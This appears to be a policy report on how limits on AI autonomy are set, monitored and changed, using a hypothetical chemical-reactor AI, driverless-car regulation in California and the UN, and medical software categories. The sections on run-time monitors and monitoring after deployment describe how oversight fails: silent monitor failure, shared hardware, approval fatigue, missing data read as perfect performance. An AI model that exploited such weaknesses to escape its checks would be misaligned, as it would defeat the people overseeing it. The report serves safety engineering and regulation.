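Regulators can also share what they learn. The sandbox included the Environment Agency, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator and the Health and Safety Executive, which helps regulate Britain's chemical plants.

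### Exceptions and waivers

Emergencies can create pressure to raise a limit. If a chemical plant makes a medicine that hospitals urgently need, the company might ask to let the AI control the coolant before the assessment is complete.

Some rules let officials waive or postpone required checks in exceptional cases. Under the US Department of Defense directive, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need, although the weapon still needs a legal review. The AI Act lets a national authority permit a high-risk system for a limited period while its conformity assessment continues, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. In some urgent cases, police or civil protection authorities can start using a system and apply for permission afterwards, but they must stop at once if the authority refuses.

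A waiver needs a time limit because an emergency measure can easily become normal practice. It should also record who approved it and which evidence is missing. No waiver should allow the company to disable the reactor's trip. An urgent need for the product does not make a runaway reaction less likely, and the trip matters most when the AI has not been fully assessed.

### Who may lower a limit in an emergency?

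The person at the controls should be able to lower the limit immediately. The company should be able to do so across all its plants, for instance if staff at one plant find a fault in a shared model. Regulators need the same power in case a company will not act. ONR can order a nuclear site to shut down an operation, and under the AI Act national authorities can order a company to correct a dangerous system or withdraw it from the market.

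The developer should warn its customers as soon as it finds a fault, but it should not remotely switch off a safety-critical system. If the reactor's AI stopped without warning while controlling the coolant, the operator might not take over in time. The warning should go to the plant, where the operator can move the reactor to a fallback the staff have practised using.

Operators also need to know that the company will not punish them for stopping the AI unnecessarily. If they hesitate for fear of punishment, the company could lose the reactor, whereas a false alarm may waste a batch of product. Restarting the AI at its old level of authority should require approval from someone other than the production manager, after engineers have found out why the operator stopped it.

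## What is monitored after deployment, and what changes a limit?

Once an AI system is in service, the company that runs it should watch for small failures that could precede an accident, and decide in advance how many of them will lower the limit. In the reactor, these include bad coolant proposals, temperatures near the trip point, and operators approving mistakes. Raising a limit should take longer than lowering it, because a good record is evidence only about the conditions and software version it came from.

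### Why accidents are too rare to rely on

The chemical plant's target is one burst vessel in 10,000 years. Suppose a bad update raises the true rate to one in 100 years. The plant would still have about a 90 per cent chance of running for ten years without an accident:

e^(−10 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.90

Ten quiet years therefore say very little about whether the plant meets its target or is 100 times too dangerous. The company needs to count events that happen more often:

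| What to watch | In the reactor example | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | The trip shuts the reactor down | The plant as a whole is less safe |
| Near misses | The temperature almost reaches the trip point | Safety margins are shrinking |
| Overrides | The operator rejects a proposal | The AI is worse, or the operator trusts it less |
| Departures from the operational design domain | The AI is still running during start-up | People or equipment are not enforcing the limit |
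| Input data | Temperatures rise faster than in the training data | Earlier test results may no longer apply |
| Supervision | Operators approve planted errors | Operator approval is a weaker safeguard |

If overrides fall from ten a month to two, the AI may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists "approval fatigue" as a typical problem for AI agents that work with a person in the loop. Planting a known number of errors can show which has happened, because the company can then measure how many the operators catch.

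Changes in the input data can make an AI system less reliable even if every reading stays within its permitted range. Adelard says that a learned model tends to perform best on the kinds of input most common in its training data. With the earlier miss rates of 0.1 per cent for slow temperature rises and 2 per cent for fast ones, a new recipe that increased the share of fast rises from 10 to 50 per cent would raise the overall miss rate from 0.29 to 1.05 per cent without any change to the model. A slowly degrading sensor can have a similar effect. The operators may not notice, because their trust comes from the months when the AI worked well.

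### Choosing thresholds in advance

As with the expert panel, the company should choose its thresholds before it sees any results. In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks applicants to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods as they prepare for service. For the reactor, the metric could be the number of unsafe proposals, with a target of no more than 1 per cent of all proposals, a threshold of three unsafe proposals, and an evaluation period of one month.

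Applicants should also decide which data to record. The data should reveal near misses and any gradual loss of safety margin, show whether the designers' assumptions about operating conditions still hold, and be detailed enough for engineers to find the cause of a problem.

EASA calls this process *continuous safety assessment*. One way to do it is to repeat the original safety calculation with figures from service. Suppose the chemical company assumed one dangerous temperature rise a year and had a trip that fails once in 10,000 demands. If the plant then recorded four rises in its first year, the expected accident rate would be four times the target:

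4 per year × 0.0001 = 0.0004 per year

If the true rate were one a year, four rises in a year would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so the company should not dismiss them as bad luck.

In aviation, this assessment fits into existing law. Manufacturers must already collect and analyse service data and report potentially unsafe conditions. If a condition proves unsafe, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive that sets the required action and a deadline. But EASA's guidance contains no numerical thresholds for AI, and the agency expects good practice to emerge from experience.

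Nuclear guidance has a similar gap. Nuclear Engineering International describes a study for the US nuclear regulator that found potential gaps concerning AI in 71 regulatory guides. The largest group dealt with periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, and was written on the assumption that people would do this work by hand.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires companies to track *safety performance indicators*. Philip Koopman, who led the standard's development, explains the term in a Safe Autonomy blog post, *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). He defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, linked to a particular claim in the safety case. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to correct its argument.

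Suppose the reactor's safety case claims that operators catch at least 90 per cent of the AI's errors. If they caught only 20 of the last 30 planted errors, that claim would almost certainly be false, even if the plant had never had an accident. By contrast, how smoothly a self-driving car takes corners is useful to know but is not a safety performance indicator unless a safety claim depends on it.

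In slides on the standard, Edge Case Research (2020) lists three things to check with the indicators: whether the system behaves safely, whether the safety case's assumptions are true, and whether field data look as expected. Checking the assumptions is especially valuable because it can reveal a false one before it causes harm.

Some indicators make sense only for a whole fleet. Koopman gives the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. If incidents occur at exactly that rate, a fleet that has driven 50 million kilometres has about a 39 per cent chance of at least one, so a single incident is weak evidence against the safety case. The chance of three or more is only about 1.4 per cent, so three would be a strong reason to doubt it.

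According to UL, the standard does not define pass or fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk. The company has to choose the thresholds, and a company that sets them too loosely could comply with the standard without ever having to act. Someone who doesn't benefit from keeping the AI running should therefore approve the thresholds.

### A trigger for the reactor

Suppose the reactor's AI proposes a coolant change only when it predicts a clear benefit, about 50 times a month. Engineers replay every proposal in a simulator and count the ones that would have sent the temperature outside its safe range. The company assumes that 1 per cent of proposals are unsafe and wants to know if the share rises to 5 per cent.

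If proposals are independent and each has a probability *p* of being unsafe, the chance of exactly *k* unsafe ones in a month is:

P(*k*) = C(50, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* proposals out of 50. The chance of three or more is 1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2). The table compares this threshold with a stricter and a looser one:

| Unsafe proposals needed to trigger action | False alarms when the rate is still 1% | Chance of detecting a 5% rate in one month |
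|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 8.9% of months (about one a year) | 72% |
| 3 or more | 1.4% of months (about one in six years) | 46% |
| 4 or more | 0.16% of months (about one in 50 years) | 24% |

With a threshold of three, the company would take just over two months on average to detect the change. By then the AI would have made about five unsafe proposals. If operators caught only 40 per cent of them, about three would have reached the coolant valve. A false alarm would be a much smaller loss, taking some engineering time and perhaps reducing production a little.

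The company could therefore use both of the lower thresholds, starting an investigation after two unsafe proposals in a month and automatically reducing the AI's authority after three. Reducing authority after only two would restrict a good system about once a year, and managers who got used to false alarms might start to ignore real ones.

If the company instead counted over three months and acted on five or more unsafe proposals out of 150, it would detect a 5 per cent rate about 87 per cent of the time and have a false alarm in 1.8 per cent of periods. Three separate monthly checks would detect that rate about 84 per cent of the time, with at least one false alarm in 4.1 per cent of three-month periods. The longer count is more accurate, but it could leave a much worse system running for three months, so the company should keep the monthly check for large changes and add the three-month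 count for smaller ones.

All these figures assume that the engineers recognise every unsafe proposal. If they missed half, the monthly chance of detecting a 5 per cent rate of unsafe proposals with a threshold of three would fall from 46 to about 13 per cent. Counting only the proposals that operators reject would be even riskier, because a careless operator would reject fewer unsafe ones and make the AI look safer.

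### Monitors that act immediately

A monthly count cannot stop a coolant command that could cause a runaway reaction within minutes. A *run-time monitor* can, by checking the system while it works and taking control away from it if necessary. Adelard's report for ONR describes three kinds:

- **Environment monitors** check that the inputs and surroundings are within the operational design domain. In the reactor, one could stop the AI when the two temperature sensors disagree.
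- **Health monitors** look for signs inside the AI system that it is uncertain or working outside the range where it performs well.
- **Behaviour monitors** check the AI's outputs. One could block any command that would reduce the coolant below a safe minimum.

Adelard distinguishes between the *safe region*, where the system remains safe, and the *effective region*, where testing has shown that it does its job. Normal operation should lie inside both. For example, an AI that always chose maximum cooling might be safe but useless, and the monitors should intervene in that case too.

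The reactor is relatively easy to monitor. Checking whether a photograph has enough light for a vision system is much harder, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to recognise inputs unlike the training data. Health monitors are also limited because nearly all are part of the AI component or depend on its outputs. A behaviour monitor with fixed limits is the best choice for the coolant valve.

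Where conventional software cannot check an output, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) suggests letting a simpler AI model, such as a decision tree, veto the main model's output. Engineers can follow how a decision tree reaches its result more easily than they can with a neural network. But some wrong answers look plausible, and people and monitors may both miss them until other parts of the plant are affected.

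Another option is to try each proposed action on a *digital twin*, a detailed simulation of the plant, before carrying it out. This check is only as reliable as the simulator, which might again leave out sensor drift.

Every monitor also needs a fallback. Adelard expects this to be a person in most cases, because a conventional system that could do the AI's job would have made the AI unnecessary. The reactor has a better option, an ordinary controller that could take over the cooling while the operator works out what happened, though it would waste a little more coolant. If the temperature kept rising, the trip would shut the reactor down.

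### When the monitor fails

A monitor can fail by missing a dangerous command, raising false alarms or stopping altogether. Without a regular signal from the monitor, one that had stopped would look the same as one that had found nothing wrong. The chemical company can make this kind of failure safer by having the monitor send such a signal to the valve. If the signal stops, control passes to the ordinary controller.

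Some faults stay hidden until the plant needs the monitor, so staff have to test it. If a fault is equally likely at any time between tests, it will on average go unnoticed for half the interval. For a monitor that develops such a fault once in ten years, the share of time it is out of action is roughly:

0.1 faults per year × test interval in years ÷ 2

This is 5 per cent with yearly tests and about 0.4 per cent with monthly tests. Monthly testing is a cheap improvement, provided staff test the whole chain from sensor to valve, not just the monitor's software.

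A monitor may also fail at the same time as the AI. Safe Autonomy's blog describes self-driving vehicles whose emergency disengagement button sends its signal to the main autonomy computer. If that computer fails, the button may not work either. The reactor's monitor should therefore have its own sensor, computer and power supply, and be able to disconnect the AI from the valve without relying on the AI. Even then, the trip must remain separate from both the monitor and the AI.

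Long-term monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. If the recording software crashes, the monthly count of unsafe proposals will be zero, which looks like perfect performance. The company should treat missing data as a reason to reduce the AI's authority.

### Rules for changing the limit

The company can write its responses down before the AI enters service:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
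| Two unsafe proposals in a month | Engineers investigate |
| Three or more in a month, or five or more in three months | The AI may give warnings but not propose changes |
| A command from the AI leads to a trip | The AI stops until engineers find and correct the cause |
| Monitoring data are missing | The AI may give warnings only |
| Operators miss too many planted errors | The safety case stops counting their approval as a safeguard |
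| A supplier retrains the model | The new version starts at the lowest stage |
| Twelve months pass without a renewal | The permission expires |

Reductions in a limit should take effect automatically, because if they need approval at a meeting, people who benefit from the AI can argue for a delay. Regulators can also intervene, for example by suspending a driverless car company's permit. Adelard distinguishes between controlling an error, which prevents further harm, and correcting it so that it does not happen again. Stopping the AI only controls the error, so the AI should not get its authority back until the error is corrected.

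**Expiry dates** make somebody look at the evidence even when nothing has gone wrong. Without one, a permission can stay in force after the people who understood why it was safe have left. If the permission expires every year, the company has to show that the plant, the model and the operators are still similar to those in the original safety case. If the company didn't do this in time, the AI would go back to only giving warnings.

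**Increases** should happen in stages. The AI could first run in the background while engineers compare its choices with the operator's. It could then propose changes, and later adjust the flow itself, first by up to 2 per cent and finally by up to 5 per cent. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) similarly says that operators should start with stricter controls when they are very unsure how reliable the AI is, and can remove some later if experience shows they are unnecessarily burdensome. ONR adds that companies may need to design for this from the start, since a plant built around one level of control may be hard to adjust.

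A promotion should require stronger evidence than the absence of alarms. By the formula for failure-free tests, 299 safe proposals in a row would give 95 per cent confidence that the unsafe rate is below 1 per cent. At 50 proposals a month, collecting them would take about six months. A system with a true unsafe rate of 1 per cent would have a 5 per cent chance of passing, so to be likely to pass, the AI would need a rate considerably lower than the company originally assumed.

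**Updates** need more judgement. ONR says that not every change requires complete revalidation, and recommends assessing whether a change affects the inputs, the data quality, the model's behaviour or any safety function that depends on the model. This advice is sensible for a new control-room screen but less helpful for a retrained model, which needs a full set of tests before it can control the coolant valve. Medical regulators, by contrast, let some manufacturers agree certain changes in advance.

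A system that learns continuously would need constant re-approval. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says its proposed framework prevents adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems. The chemical company should do the same by freezing each version it approves.

### Should good service earn more autonomy?

There are good reasons to let experience raise a limit. Real operation includes awkward conditions that test designers forget, and a limit that never moves could keep a useful system out of service forever. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for aircraft. The early evidence has to support only the first six months of flights by a small fleet. If those flights go well, they become part of the evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

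*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a mathematical version of this for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping". It ties each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of the chance that the vehicles will operate without a failure for a limited future period.

Without strong earlier evidence, trust in a system grows slowly. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rough rule, a system has at least a 90 per cent chance of avoiding failure only for a further period up to one-ninth as long as its failure-free record. By that standard, nine months without a failure would justify only one more month at the same plant.

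Limits can depend on a system's record in service, as they do for long-distance flights by twin-engine aircraft. US rules kept these aircraft within an hour's flight of a suitable airport unless the regulator authorised them to go further, according to a 2003 notice on GovInfo. The FAA's *Appendix K* includes a route to approval based on service experience, which normally requires the world fleet of an aircraft and engine combination to accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours. For flights up to two hours from an airport, engines must shut down in flight no more than 0.05 times per 1,000 hours. The rate must stay at or below 0.02 for flights up to three hours away and 0.01 for most longer ones, according to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile.

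The US Code of Federal Regulations requires an airline to carry out a comprehensive review of its operations, looking for common causes and systemic errors, if its engine shutdown rate over 12 months exceeds a set value.

The system works partly because engine shutdowns happen often enough for the regulator to measure their rate without waiting for crashes. At the highest permitted rate, 250,000 hours would include about 12 shutdowns. A shutdown is also obvious, while a bad AI proposal can look reasonable. A single reactor running without a break would take more than 28 years to reach 250,000 hours, and its AI would probably have changed many times by then.

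Experience with an old version or in old conditions still has some value. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), assessors start with 80 per cent confidence in a self-driving vehicle's safety. After 200 failure-free scenarios in new conditions, their confidence rises to 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 89.9 per cent, but further old evidence adds almost nothing. The calculation assumes that the new conditions are probably no harder than the old ones, which the chemical company could not assume if it moved its AI to a reactor with a more dangerous recipe.

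Rare conditions are a bigger problem. If a combination of hot weather and sensor drift happens at a plant once in ten years on average, there is about a 74 per cent chance that it won't happen in a given three years. The AI's record for those years could then be perfect without providing any information about how it would respond to that combination.

A good record can also be partly a result of the limit itself. While the AI only makes proposals, the operator can block the bad ones, so three years without a dangerous rise is partly due to the operator. Moving the AI up a stage removes some of that protection. Koopman and Beth Osyk warn that supervising self-driving test vehicles can become harder as the technology improves, so the operator might not make up for the lost protection.

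A good record should therefore justify more autonomy only in the conditions it covers. After a successful year, the reactor's AI might be allowed to make slightly larger coolant changes during steady production. It should not gain permission to control start-up, which it has never done, or to operate during a heatwave, which it has handled only in simulation.

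## How have limits on driverless vehicles been raised and withdrawn?

Driverless cars have the fullest public record of limits being raised and withdrawn. In California, companies have gained wider permissions mainly by testing their cars, certifying that they were ready and updating their software. The state has withdrawn permissions after a few specific incidents, some of which injured nobody. The cars have now driven far enough to be compared with human drivers, and the comparison strongly favours them on city streets. But it excludes freeways, and California banned the leading company from freeways in November 2026.

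### What the SAE levels measure

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within stated areas or conditions and stops safely by itself if something fails, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Level 5 has no restrictions on area or conditions.

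The automation levels describe how the car and the driver divide the work, not how well either does it. A Level 4 car keeps that classification even if it drives into floodwater, so a regulator needs other evidence to decide where, when and how fast it may drive.

### UN and British rules

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, let cars keep their lane without the driver's constant attention at up to 60 km/h, on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. In practice, this restricted automated lane keeping to motorway traffic jams. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h, at which a car has almost five times as much kinetic energy. Few cars with this feature were on sale by then, so the increase cannot have been based on a long record of safe driving at 60 km/h.

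The UN's newer rules, set out in two texts, rely on safety cases. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), one of the texts requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test the car in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case, and monitor the car after deployment.

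The other text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received it on 28 July and will consider it adopted unless countries block it within six months of being notified, so it cannot be adopted before late January 2027. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

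Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. According to the law firm CMS, it aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

The UK government has not yet decided how to apply that standard. Its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), which closed on 9 September, asked for views on the principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* says the first parts of the Act to take effect provide a legal basis for taxi- and bus-style services, but the detailed rules on authorisation and enforcement were still pending.

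### How California raised its limits

California has allowed tests with a safety driver since 2014 and without one since 2018. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and "deployment", which means offering a service to the public. Robotaxi companies must also meet the requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission, as the law firm Covington (2026) notes.

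Each permit also limits the operating conditions. In October 2018, Waymo, a sister company of Google, received California's first permit to test without a driver. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) reports that the permit covered driving within a mapped area, by day or night and in fog or light rain, on city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 mph.

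Waymo moved more slowly than that permit might suggest, and its robotaxis began freeway rides only in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). That same month, the DMV expanded the company's permitted area from the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and mainly the city of Los Angeles to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

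The rules at the time required little measured evidence for such steps. Manufacturers certified that their vehicles could obey the rules of the road, but did not have to drive a set distance under one permit before getting the next, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

California's stricter rules, approved on 28 April 2026, require companies to complete 50,000 miles at each testing phase for ordinary vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones, and to prepare a safety case (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

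Even a spotless 50,000 miles says little about crashes. Waymo estimates that human-driven cars are in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the kinds of city streets it uses. Over 50,000 miles, drivers with that record would expect:

0.05 million miles × 3.77 per million miles ≈ 0.19 injury crashes

They would have about an 83 per cent chance of having no injury crashes. A company would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do better than this. The mileage requirement can expose a very bad system, but most of the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case.

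### The Cruise suspension

Before 2026, the DMV's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), to expand its commercial service to all hours. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to close the whole service, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

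On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet.

The DMV said that Cruise first showed it a video that ended before the dragging, while Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. The firm also found that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging and did not mention it. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report that left out the dragging.

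The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the collision. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver. GM decided in late 2024 to stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business and now uses the technology to improve its driver-assistance system.

The first failure was in the car's fallback, which was to pull over after a collision. That is usually sensible, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car. Halving the fleet could not have prevented this, because it did not change how each car would behave.

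The more serious failure for limit-setting was in reporting. The DMV depended on Cruise to describe the crash, and Cruise stood to lose its permit if it described the crash fully. The DMV acted firmly once it knew what had happened. After a serious crash, regulators should therefore get the recorded data directly instead of relying on a presentation by the company.

The DMV had known about cars stuck in traffic lanes only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly. The 2026 rules require companies to report each such stoppage, including how long it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. The DMV can now also restrict a company's fleet size, area, hours, speed or weather conditions, or require a person in the car.

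The DMV had withdrawn a driverless permit once before. In October 2021, a test car from Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. A diagnostic check had mistaken a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. By late 2022 the company had its permit back, on condition that a safety driver was present. This one crash justified the withdrawal because it showed that a false alarm in a safety check could leave a moving car with nothing controlling it.

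### Waymo's freeway ban

The DMV used its new powers on Waymo within seven months. The table shows how the company's permission to use freeways changed.

| Date | Event | Effect on freeway driving |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo starts freeway rides | Begins |
| May 2026 | Cars drive into active construction zones | Waymo pauses it |
| June 2026 | Waymo recalls 3,871 driving systems | Still paused |
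| Late July 2026 | Waymo has updated the software | About to resume in the Bay Area |
| 5 November 2026 | Three cars enter a closed section of Highway 101 | Continues |
| 6 November 2026 | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | Continues |
| 11 November 2026 | The DMV changes Waymo's permit | Banned in California |
| 17 November 2026 | The ban becomes public | Waymo has paused it in every market |

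NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, confirmed in a 2026 letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy for the June recall. Barmann (2026) reported the planned return to freeways in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. After the November incidents, the DMV called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions.

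The ban is a good example of a narrow limit because Waymo's taxis can still use city streets, where the problem did not arise. The DMV also tied the end of the ban to performance instead of a date. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo must prove its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV was right to act before anyone was hurt, since a car driving at speed among road workers could easily kill one.

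The return in the summer was the weak step, because a software update is not evidence that the problem has gone. Potter says Waymo's June report described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. If there were 12, spread evenly over six months of freeway service, that would be two a month. A month without any would then happen about 14 per cent of the time even if the update had done nothing:

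e^(−2) ≈ 0.14

Six weeks without an incursion, with the same amount of driving, would bring this down to about 5 per cent. Waymo could have done that driving with specialists behind the wheel. Even that result would show only that incursions had become less common, not that they were rare enough.

On 21 November, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other manual traffic control. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, and the second is for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

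Waymo has also tightened its own limits without an order from the state. Its software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), Waymo narrowed the operational design domain of every affected vehicle by 20 April 2026, by adding weather restrictions and changing its maps. It reported the recall on 1 May, before it had a permanent fix for the software.

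### School buses

In Texas and many other US states, drivers must stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. In 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly and then drove on too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces this to a software release dated 20 August.

The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive past. An improvement to one part of the software had made a previously harmless feature dangerous, so evidence from the older version no longer applied.

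Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September 2025, and engineers identified the cause in October. The company installed a fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Incidents continued after the fix. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The inquiry does not establish that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

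At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The car had stopped correctly and the human check made it less safe, so better driving software alone would not have prevented the error. The NTSB is still investigating.

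Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do this before it decided on the recall. A robotaxi that occasionally passes a school bus may look acceptable compared with the average driver, but it would not meet Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver.

Austin's school district cited 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving when pupils were usually being picked up or dropped off. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. Stopping during those hours would have been a sensible temporary measure, because it would have protected children whether the mistake came from the software or from a remote assistant.

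NHTSA is also investigating a 23 January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026).

### Does Waymo crash less than human drivers?

Waymo's cars almost certainly have far fewer injury crashes per mile on city streets than the average human driver. Waymo's published comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

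The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and mileage data for the same areas. Waymo's researchers adjust it to reflect where in each city the taxis drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. The last column gives approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals, which are based on the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply and treat the human rate as exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate interval |
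|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The interval for serious crashes is wide because Waymo had only about three. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo does not report deaths separately. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would have fewer than three over this distance, which is too few for a useful comparison.

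Waymo wrote the analysis, which is the main reason for caution. But it has published its methods in peer-reviewed papers, and other researchers can check the results using public crash reports and free mileage data. The law also requires companies to report crashes to NHTSA, so Waymo can't leave out the bad ones. This makes the analysis much better than an unsupported claim by a manufacturer, although a replication by researchers with no ties to the company would be better still.

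Another objection is that Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers by assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human benchmark would fall to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74 per cent, rather than 82.

The average driver is also an easy benchmark to beat. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a local crash rate for sober drivers. It cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, that used newer cars as a tougher benchmark. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than those cars, compared with 92 per cent fewer than cars overall. People who drive newer cars are not necessarily careful drivers, so these figures do little to show whether Waymo meets the British standard.

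Analysts also point out that the taxis drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). The benchmark excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, and none of the cities gets much snow. The results combine many software versions, so the average could be good even if one release was bad.

More importantly for setting limits, crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the Highway 101 incursion, so neither would have worsened the figures in the table above. The DMV's ban is therefore compatible with Waymo's excellent record, which supports driverless taxis on city streets. The incursions showed that the taxis were not ready to drive on freeways.

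### Fields with fewer events

Few other industries could produce a comparison like Waymo's, because its cars drive millions of miles a week and a faulty release soon has many chances to fail. The school bus software reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and Waymo recorded the first known mistake within about a week. The chemical reactor has only about one dangerous temperature rise a year, so it could run for years before anyone noticed a faulty update.

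Other industries can still copy how California now changes its limits. A regulator can restrict only the activity that has gone wrong, demand the original data, and keep the restriction until the company shows that its fix works. This doesn't require hundreds of millions of miles of driving, since a few construction-zone incidents were enough to show the DMV that the earlier fix was inadequate.

Plants could also pool their records. A hundred similar reactors using the same version of the AI would together have about 100 dangerous rises a year, enough to notice a serious fault much sooner. But all of them would share any such fault until it was found, so every plant would still need its own trip.

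## How are limits set for AI in medical care?

Regulators set limits on medical AI mainly according to how ill the patient is and how much the software's output influences the patient's care. Until recently, a clinician nearly always had to approve each decision as well. That began to change in 2018, when the US regulator authorised a system that diagnoses an eye disease by itself. In January 2026, Utah launched a trial of an AI system that renews prescriptions. The trial began with a doctor approving every renewal, but the state plans to drop that requirement if the system proves safe.

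### Categories and device classes

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, proposed its risk categories for medical software in 2014. They run from I, the lowest impact on patients, to IV. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the full grid on its website:

| What the output does | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
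|---|---|---|---|
| Informs the patient's care | I | I | II |
| Drives the patient's care | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

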